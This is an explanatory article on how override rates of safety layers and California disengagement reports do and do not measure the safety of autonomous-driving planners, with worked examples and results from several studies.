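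United Nations Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and take over the driving for part of a trip. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) explains that such a system must avoid every collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation uses models of driver behaviour with fixed response times and braking rates to decide which collisions are preventable. One model assumes a response time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². Another, which represents a "careful and competent" human driver, assumes a response time of 0.6 seconds and braking that builds up to 7.59 m/s².

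These numbers are a benchmark for what a driver can just manage in an emergency, not settings for RSS. With the first pair for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, RSS would require a gap of only 33 m at 30 m/s. A company that copied these numbers into its override layer would be using an emergency limit to set everyday following distance.

The benchmarks also give different results. De Gelder and Op den Camp ran both on cut-ins, cut-outs and braking manoeuvres from German motorway recordings, with starting headways from 2 seconds down to 0.2. The time to collision fell below one second much more often with the first model than with the second. The results also depended on how the researchers simplified each manoeuvre, for instance by assuming that a car cutting in holds a constant speed. Even with a regulator's numbers, whether a crash counts as preventable can therefore depend on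 modelling choices that the regulation doesn't explain.

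## What override counts say about a planner

The values in the safety model also affect how often the override layer overrides the planner. The override rate depends partly on the planner, but also on the traffic, the layer's settings and what the layer does once it has control, so fewer overrides don't necessarily mean better driving. Disengagements, where automated driving ends altogether, are counted separately, and that count has its own problems.

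### What the rate is made of

An override requires a demanding situation, such as a car cutting in, and a proposal outside the safety envelope. If a planner never leaves the envelope in easy traffic, then

override rate = h · q

where h is the share of steps spent in hard situations and q is the probability that the planner proposes something outside the envelope in one of them. The value of q depends on the planner and on how strict the envelope is.

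In an invented example, a safety override layer rejects any proposal that would lead to a headway below a set minimum. In hard situations, each planner's proposed headways are normally distributed around a mean, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. Each planner makes ten proposals per second.

| Planner | Typical headway (s) | Hard steps | Minimum headway (s) | Outside the envelope when hard | Overridden steps per hour |
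|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, suburb | 2.0 | 2% | 1.2 | 2.3% | 16 |
| B, city centre | 2.0 | 20% | 1.2 | 2.3% | 164 |
| C, city centre | 2.2 | 20% | 1.2 | 0.6% | 45 |
| A, looser limit | 2.0 | 2% | 1.0 | 0.6% | 4 |
| A, stricter limit | 2.0 | 2% | 1.6 | 15.9% | 114 |

Planners A and B drive equally well, but B has ten times as many overrides because it works in the city. Planner C keeps a longer headway than A but has almost three times as many overrides. Raising the headway limit for A from 1.2 to 1.6 seconds gives it seven times as many overrides, although its driving hasn't changed.

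*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) reports how much the override rate varies between scenarios for one planner and one layer. The layer uses two neural networks. One estimates whether the planner will stay safe without correction, and the other estimates whether a correction could still return the car to a state the planner can handle. The layer corrects the trajectory when the first estimate is low and the second is high enough.

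Guan and Li tested the override layer on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. In the 1,464 that the planner had completed safely alone, the layer was active 1.19% of the time. In the 244 where the planner alone had collided or left the drivable area, it was active 39.36% of the time. At these rates, if all scenarios were equally long, the layer would be active about 1.6% of the time in a test set where the planner alone fails in 1% of scenarios, and about 20% of the time in one where it fails in half. Guan and Li sorted the scenarios by this planner's own failures, so the difference between the two groups reflects the planner's weaknesses as well as the traffic.

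A planner that triggers no overrides may still be driving unsafely. In about 42 of the 244 unsafe scenarios, the layer never intervened, so the car presumably failed as it had without the layer. The layer intervened in the other 202 and prevented the failure in 117 of them. It also intervened in about 85 scenarios that the planner would have completed safely without help.

### Changing only the layer

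*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a layer that gives each proposed trajectory a score from 0 to 1, based on collision risk, staying on the road and in lane, and progress. It rejects trajectories below a minimum score. The developers kept the planner fixed and tried six minimum scores on 34 simulated routes:

| Minimum score | Steps with a rejected proposal | Collisions per route | Routes that timed out |
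|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 0.18 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 0.7% | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.43 | 1.1% | 0.06 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 1.0% | 0.15 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 4.2% | 0.03 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 8.6% | 0 | 12 |

The highest override rate is twelve times the lowest, even though the planner is the same throughout. The strictest setting prevented every collision, but more than a third of the routes timed out.

Surprisingly, the loosest setting led to more rejections than the next three. This may be chance, given only 34 routes, or a loose layer may let the car get into positions where even a lenient check rejects many proposals. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), which studies a simple wheeled vehicle model, allows for this effect by defining the intervention rate as an average over the states that the policy visits with the shield on. Changing the layer changes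 those states, so the two factors in the formula above aren't fully independent. The paper interprets a high rate as a mismatch between the shield and the policy, which could be the fault of either.

The override count also depends on what the layer does after it rejects a proposal. With the same planner, a version of *AutoAgent0*'s layer that only brakes triggered 54.2 times per kilometre. The full version, which searches for another manoeuvre such as driving around an obstacle, triggered 20.3 times. According to *AutoAgent0*, the full version resolved problems that the braking version had to keep containing. The full version also completed more routes successfully (83%, up from 74%), but it had more collisions (0.145 per route, up from 0.05).

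When the developers replaced the full version's own detections with exact data from the simulator, it triggered more often, 26.2 times per kilometre, and collisions fell to 0.11 per route. The lower trigger rate with its own detections may therefore have been partly due to hazards that the layer failed to detect.

### SafetyNet in San Francisco

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) used the override rate to assess a learned planner on public roads. The team, at Level 5, the self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, trained the planner to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. The planner receives the positions of surrounding road users, a detailed map, traffic light states and the route, and outputs a trajectory. Training also penalized jerk and sharp curves in the trajectory.

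A rule-based fallback layer then checks three things:

- whether the car can follow the trajectory within limits on acceleration, jerk, curvature and steering;
- whether the trajectory obeys stop signs, red lights and right of way, and stays on the drivable surface;
- whether it would touch another road user's predicted position, or leave too little distance, headway or time to collision.

If any check fails, the layer generates alternatives that hold a speed, keep a distance or stop. The car follows the permitted alternative closest to the planner's trajectory.

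The layer wasn't used in training, so the planner couldn't adapt to it. This makes the planner's override rate easier to interpret than that of a planner trained with the layer.

Vitelli and colleagues first compared the planner with and without the layer in simulation, using 80 hours of recordings that they had kept out of training. Other vehicles followed their recorded paths but could brake for the car. These are the events per 1,000 miles:

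| Event | Planner alone | With the layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Discomfort braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 | +30% |

A close call means the car comes within 25 cm of another road user, has a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, or has a headway below one second. Discomfort braking means a jerk below −5 m/s³. The car counts as passive if it is more than 5 m/s slower than the recorded human driver and has fallen behind that driver's position.

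Discomfort braking fell sharply, even though overrides often cause jerk. Here the planner itself proposed abrupt braking, and the layer rejected many of those proposals. The driving also became more passive, which Vitelli and colleagues regard as a necessary trade-off.

Planners trained on less than 50 hours of data drove erratically on their own, but even they had close to zero collisions with the override layer on. The combined system's collision rate is therefore a poor measure of the planner, and the override rate is a better one.

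The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time over more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. Vitelli and colleagues take this as confirmation that the planner can drive safely more than 90% of the time.

The override rate doesn't reliably measure how often a planner proposes dangerous trajectories. Designers typically set the limits on jerk and acceleration for comfort, so some rejected trajectories are probably safe. The layer also misses some dangerous ones. In one simulated failure, the planner drove close to the dividing line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the layer didn't check for driving close to the line.

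The fallback probably wasn't preventing a collision for most of the time it was in control. In simulation, the layer prevented about 87 collisions per 1,000 miles, or one every 11.5 miles. At that rate on the road, and at an assumed average of 15 mph, the layer would drive for about 3.6 minutes per prevented collision. The road test was too short to check this, because a car with the layer would have had only about 0.7 collisions in 150 miles at the collision rate seen in simulation.

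### How recent papers count overrides

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned planner with a rule-based one. A shared check rejects any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. The car follows the best remaining trajectory and makes an emergency stop only if the check rejects both planners' trajectories.

In 166,806 simulated steps, the learned planner's proposal failed the check 0.37% of the time and the rule-based planner's failed 0.45% of the time. Both failed together, causing an emergency stop, on only 0.12% of steps, about a third of the learned planner's rejection rate. When the learned planner drove without the second planner, the car made emergency stops on 0.31% of steps. Adding another planner can therefore greatly reduce emergency stops without improving the first one.

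The two 2026 papers on layers described above use other definitions again, as does *SafetyNet*:

| Source | What counts | Measured over | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitelli and colleagues | Fallback in control | Driving time on the road | 7.9% |
| Guan and Li | Correction active | Simulated time | 1.19% or 39.36% |
| *AutoAgent0* | Selected proposal rejected | Simulated steps | 1.1% |
| *AutoAgent0* | Recovery triggered | Simulated kilometres | 20.3 per km |
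| Le Large and colleagues | Learned planner's proposal rejected | Simulated steps | 0.37% |
| Le Large and colleagues | Emergency stop | Simulated steps | 0.12% |

These figures can't rank the planners, because the traffic, the checks and the units all differ.

The override count for a single encounter can vary with the unit counted. In one scenario Guan and Li describe, the car approached a red light while another vehicle entered its path from the side. The layer made three corrections lasting 2.1 seconds in total. That could count as one scenario with an override, three interventions or, at ten steps per second, 21 overridden steps. The corrections also differed in importance. Removing either of the first two caused a collision, while removing the last only reduced the smallest clearance from 53 to 45 cm.

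The denominator matters as well. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that adding a refinement and execution system to an existing planner cut its collisions on 220 routes from 117 to 97, a drop of 17%. Collisions per kilometre fell by 31%, from 8.19 to 5.62, because the car completed more of each route. Override rates also depend on the denominator. Time spent parked adds hours and steps without overrides, so it lowers the rate per hour or per step but not the rate per kilometre.

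### When the rate becomes a training target

The override rate is most informative when the planner wasn't trained to lower it. If training penalizes overrides, the rate partly reflects the size of the penalty, as in the earlier acceleration example. Choosing between trained planners by their override rates creates a milder version of the same problem.

Once training targets the rate, it can fall for reasons that have little to do with better driving:

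| Why the rate fell | Margin | Progress | Collisions with the layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner drives better | Larger in hard situations | Similar or better | Fewer |
| The planner sits just inside the limit | Mostly just above zero | Similar or better | Few, if the limit is sound |
| The planner stops making progress | Often large | Worse | Fewer |

Tightening the limit slightly exposes a planner that sits just inside it, while turning the layer off does not. Suppose a planner always proposes a headway of 1.21 seconds and the layer enforces a minimum of 1.2 seconds. The planner's override rate is zero, but it would jump to 100% if the minimum rose to 1.25 seconds. The same change increases the share of hard steps in which planner A from the first table is outside the envelope from 2.3% to 3.0%.

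The standard DQN planner tested by Kamran and colleagues needed little emergency intervention, but it was by far the slowest at intersections. It still needed little when the researchers raised the sensor noise well beyond the training level, while their distributional planner needed more than before. Judged by intervention alone, the slow planner would seem more robust than the distributional one.

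A low override rate can be a real improvement even if training targeted it. *Beyond Safety Filtering* trains planners for a simulated intersection with a reward based on a barrier condition, then measures how much a barrier filter would have corrected them. This "activation degree" was 1.3% for the best planner, compared with 1.9% and 10.0% for the best planners trained with two other rewards. Some advantage is to be expected because the reward and the measurement use the same kind of condition. But the planner also scored highest on a separate measure that adds a point for each vehicle that gets through, subtracts one for each collision and penalizes rough driving, so it wasn't avoiding corrections by standing still.

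### What to report beside the rate

The most useful addition to the override rate is the distribution of margins that the planner's proposals would leave, measured from the safety layer's limit. The override rate gives only the share of proposals with a margin below zero. With the whole distribution, readers can estimate the rate under a stricter or looser limit and see whether proposals cluster just inside the current one. The estimate is approximate because a different limit would also change the situations the car gets into.

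To compare two planners, engineers can feed both the same recorded situations and check their proposals against the same envelope. This removes differences in traffic and in the envelope's strictness. The recordings don't include the problems that each planner's own driving would have created, so engineers still need a simulation in which the planners drive.

Two planners can be overridden equally often but need corrections of very different sizes. The layer might trim one planner's acceleration by 0.1 m/s² on 1% of steps and apply full braking to the other on 1% of steps. Including the size of the corrections separates minor adjustments from emergencies, and *Beyond Safety Filtering* does this with its activation degree. The simulator calculates the correction but executes the planner's original proposal, so the measurement also shows how the planner drives without help.

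Progress and jerk show the drawbacks of the overrides. On a second benchmark, *AutoAgent0*'s layer raised the same planner's success rate from 49% to 64%, but the share of driving within the comfort limits fell from 93% to 76% because the recovery manoeuvres favour safety and progress over smoothness.

Tests with the layer off show how much the planner depends on it, which success rates with the layer on do not reveal. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) reports such tests for a drone flying through narrow mazes. Even after the network was trained on the full dataset, the layer corrected about two fifths of its proposals. In one flight, the drone reached its goal with the layer on, but with the same network and the layer bypassed, it entered a turn too fast and hit the wall.

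Finally, engineers can use a breakdown of overrides by cause to see what to fix. In the *SafetyNet* simulations, the main causes were leaving the drivable surface, predicted contact with other road users, too small a gap, abrupt steering and contact with static obstacles. Vitelli and colleagues examined individual cases and found that the planner cut corners too closely, treated large vehicles as if they were ordinary size, and sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic at traffic lights. They traced the failure to yield to the artificial shifts in the car's position that they had added during training to teach the planner to recover from errors.

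Each of these faults needs a different remedy. The breakdown should also count separately the overrides caused by the layer's false detections, because retraining the planner to avoid them would teach it to brake for obstacles that aren't there.

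## Disengagement counts from road tests

A disengagement ends automated driving, usually because the safety driver takes over, whereas an override leaves the automated system driving. From 2014 to 2025, California required companies to report disengagements during tests on public roads, and people have often used the counts to judge how safe the cars are.

### What companies reported

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) quotes the old definition of a disengagement. It was a deactivation of autonomous mode after a detected failure of the technology, or when safe driving required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For cars without a driver, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

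Companies reported once a year to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the test permits. According to Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, each entry includes the date, the type of road, a description of the cause, and whether the car's own system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started the disengagement. Ward also summarizes a study of the reports up to 2020, in which test drivers started 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution.

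The latest annual reports cover December 2024 to November 2025 and more than 9 million test miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The reports leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and all driving under a commercial deployment permit. Waymo, which has such a permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, so most of those miles probably never appeared in the reports.

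### The rules since April 2026

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that ended disengagement reports. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists what companies must report instead:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after a system failure | Monthly | – | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | – |
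| Cars stuck in a traffic lane | – | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Collisions | Within days, then monthly | Within days, then monthly | Within days, then monthly |

A Level 3 system can prompt a person in the car to take over, while Level 4 and 5 systems don't depend on one. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September.

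The closest replacement for the disengagement count is the report on system failures. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Each time a test driver takes over in response to a failure, the company must report the time, the coordinates and the cause in plain language.

The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because companies had to report every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. But the old definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. If the department and the text of its own rule differed on what to report, companies probably differed from one another too. A company that reported every precautionary takeover would have looked worse than one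 that reported only those it judged necessary.

The new definition is also unclear about whether a poor decision counts as a malfunction. Suppose a planner misjudges a gap and the test driver takes over. A company could argue that this was not a malfunction because all the hardware and software worked as built. If companies read the rule this way, the new reports will reveal less about planners than the old ones did.

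The new figures can't extend the old series because they count different events. There also seems to be a gap of almost nine months between the last annual reports and the start of monthly reporting.

### Why the count is a poor measure of safety

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue that it is wrong and potentially dangerous to treat disengagements per mile as a measure of safety. One reason is that the count mixes different events. In a passive disengagement, the car detects a failure or a dangerous situation and hands over control. In an active one, the driver notices a problem that the car has missed and takes over. A car that gets better at detecting its own faults may therefore have more passive disengagements and still be safer.

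A passive disengagement can also cause the danger. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down. According to the California State Assembly, the system shut down because a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position.

Active disengagements depend on the driver's judgement. Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, because they don't trust the car in an unfamiliar situation or find the ride uncomfortable. At other times, neither the car nor the driver notices a danger and only luck prevents a crash, so no disengagement is counted.

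These errors don't stay constant over time. As the car improves, drivers tend to pay less attention and trust it more, so they become less likely to step in when they should. An invented example shows the effect on the count, per million miles:

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 100 | 50 |
| Share in which the driver takes over | 95% | 80% |
| Necessary takeovers | 95 | 40 |
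| Precautionary takeovers | 200 | 40 |
| Total disengagements | 295 | 80 |
| Dangerous situations without a takeover | 5 | 10 |

Disengagements fall by 73%, but the car gets into only 50% fewer dangerous situations. The tests become riskier because the number of dangerous situations in which nobody steps in doubles.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that the reports give companies an incentive to improve the count instead of safety. A company could test on easier roads, for example, or tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

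Even a steady decline in disengagements over several years doesn't show that the current software is safe. An update can make a car worse, and a forecast based on the old trend wouldn't reflect this until the next failures occurred.

Disengagement counts also depend on how difficult the route is. Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, measured interventions on a small automated vehicle that delivered mail on a university campus in San Diego. It drove an average of 414 m between interventions in summer but 283 m in autumn, when students returned and the routes became busier. The same safety driver made every intervention, so a change of driver can't explain the difference. Routes also differ between companies, and the California DMV notes that it did not design its disengagement reports for comparing companies.

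### What the reports are good for

Crashes are a more direct measure of safety than disengagements, but serious ones are too rare to measure it quickly. Zhao and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation calculation that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. At their latest rate, all the companies testing in California would together need about 30 years to drive that far. Disengagements are much more frequent. Ward summarizes a study that found 178 of them for every accident in the state's early reports.

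Zhao and colleagues accept that many disengagements are near misses, and that engineers can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. They also consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning future road tests. In earlier work, they used 51 months of Waymo's reports to predict the company's later disengagements.

The reports were also public and covered many companies over eleven years. *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, an early analysis by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, praised them as the only way for the public to learn what happens when companies test on public roads.

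The descriptions of causes may be more useful than the totals. The 2023 reports contain 6,584 disengagements, and Ward used software to group their descriptions by wording. The largest of the eight groups had 3,566 disengagements in which the car's decisions differed from expected safe behaviour. In 1,926 of these, or 29% of all disengagements that year, the car had made a wrong prediction and then planned an unsatisfactory movement. A planner's mistakes can therefore begin with a wrong prediction, so retraining the planner alone may not fix them.

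However, companies wrote their descriptions from templates, and the 6,584 entries contain only 312 different texts. A company that tests a lot and uses one standard phrase can dominate a category, so the 29% may not be typical of the industry. Researchers who tried to turn the reports into simulated test scenarios found that many lacked enough detail to reconstruct what had happened.

### How the definition changes the number

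A disengagement count doesn't measure how long each takeover lasts. In the campus tests by Paz and colleagues, takeovers lasted 12.5 seconds on average, and a human was driving for about 10% of the total time. From summer to autumn, interventions rose by 46% per kilometre and 35% per hour, but the share of time under human control rose by only 19%, partly because the autumn takeovers were shorter.

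In *AURA*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of takeover for small wheeled robots on pavements, such as delivery robots. When the robot meets a situation it can't handle, a human operator types an instruction, draws a path on the camera image or gives an arrow for speed and direction. The robot follows this guidance while still controlling its own movements. Ma and colleagues report that their approach reduces the frequency of takeovers by more than 44% under similar takeover conditions.

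Each instruction can guide the robot only up to a maximum duration, and that setting affects the count. As an illustration, suppose a robot meets ten difficult stretches per hour, each lasting 12 seconds, and every instruction runs for its full duration:

| Duration of an instruction | Takeovers per hour | Time under human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 30 | 150 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 10 | 200 seconds |

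With the longer duration, the number of takeovers falls by two-thirds even though the robot is no more capable, and the total time under human control rises by a third. A takeover rate is therefore hard to interpret without that total time.

Most of the takeovers in *AURA* would not count if California's rules for cars applied to them. The California DMV distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes, from a remote assistant, who gives a car information or a revised goal. A car that receives help from an assistant is still driving itself. A company could therefore lower its takeover count by replacing remote driving with remote assistance, even if its cars needed help just as often.

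### Critical disengagements and simulated replay

Some companies and independent trackers filter out precautionary takeovers by counting only "critical" disengagements, those that someone judged necessary to avoid a crash. This makes the count a better measure of safety, but the judgement is difficult because the driver has to act before knowing what the car would have done. Whoever classifies the event afterwards may also have an interest in the result, especially if they work for the company or own the car.

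Critical disengagements are also rare, which makes the rate uncertain. If a car has four in 100,000 miles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one to ten per 100,000 miles, so an update that appears to halve the rate may have had no effect.

To check whether the driver needed to take over, engineers can replay the event in simulation. They reconstruct the scene from the car's recordings, start just before the takeover, and let the automated system continue driving. If the simulated car hits something, the takeover was probably necessary.

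The result of replaying a takeover in simulation depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. After the takeover, the recording shows how other road users responded to the human driver, not to the automated system. If the simulated road users repeat those recorded movements, the simulation can produce a crash that real ones would have avoided, or miss one that the automated system would have caused. A replay can also confirm that a takeover was necessary without showing that it was well timed. Many of the real takeovers that Ren and colleagues used for training seem to have come too late.

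When engineers replay takeovers from a car with an override layer, they also have to decide whether to keep the layer on. Suppose that 12 of 100 replayed takeovers end in a crash with the layer off, but only 2 with it on. A company that published only the second figure would accurately report the whole system's failures but hide most of the planner's.

Under the new California rules, companies must report every takeover after a system failure ["irrespective of the results of simulations"], as the California DMV puts it, so they can't leave one out because the simulated car avoided a crash. The rules also give companies a reason to keep the number low. A company applying to test heavy trucks without a driver can support its application with test results from other states, but must then describe every system failure from the past year.

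### When the override layer acts first

When an override layer corrects a planner's dangerous proposal, the human driver usually doesn't need to take over. In the *SafetyNet* road tests, for example, the 7.9% of driving time under the fallback layer would not by itself count as a disengagement.

The number of takeovers therefore depends on both the planner and the layer. Suppose a planner makes 100 dangerous proposals in 10,000 miles and the layer corrects 95% of them, leaving 5 for the safety driver. After an update, the planner makes 200 dangerous proposals over the same distance, but an improved layer corrects 98%, leaving 4. The driver takes over slightly less often even though the planner makes twice as many dangerous proposals.

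The count can also hide an improvement. Zhao and colleagues note that a safety system's chance of success depends on which failures reach it. In the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, for example, the better driver's remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent.

Drivers sometimes take over in response to the override layer itself. In one report in Ward's data, a driver took over because the car had switched to a fallback trajectory immediately after the driver turned on autonomous mode. An unnecessary or abrupt override can cause a disengagement even when the planner's proposal was safe.

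California's new reports on hard braking may reveal some overrides that disengagement reports missed. They cover braking that exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by 3 m/s or more, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Companies must also report what kind of object triggered the braking, or that the system recognized none, which could help identify false detections. But braking at 4 m/s², as the layer does in the earlier RSS examples, would never appear in these reports. The reports also don't separate braking by the planner from braking by the layer.

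Engineers need to know what the layer was doing at the moment of a takeover to learn about the planner from it. If the layer had already rejected the planner's proposal, the driver may have been reacting to the correction. If the layer had approved the proposal and the takeover was still necessary, both the planner and the layer failed to account for the danger. These cases are especially important for a planner trained behind the same layer, because it may have learned unsafe driving that the layer permits.
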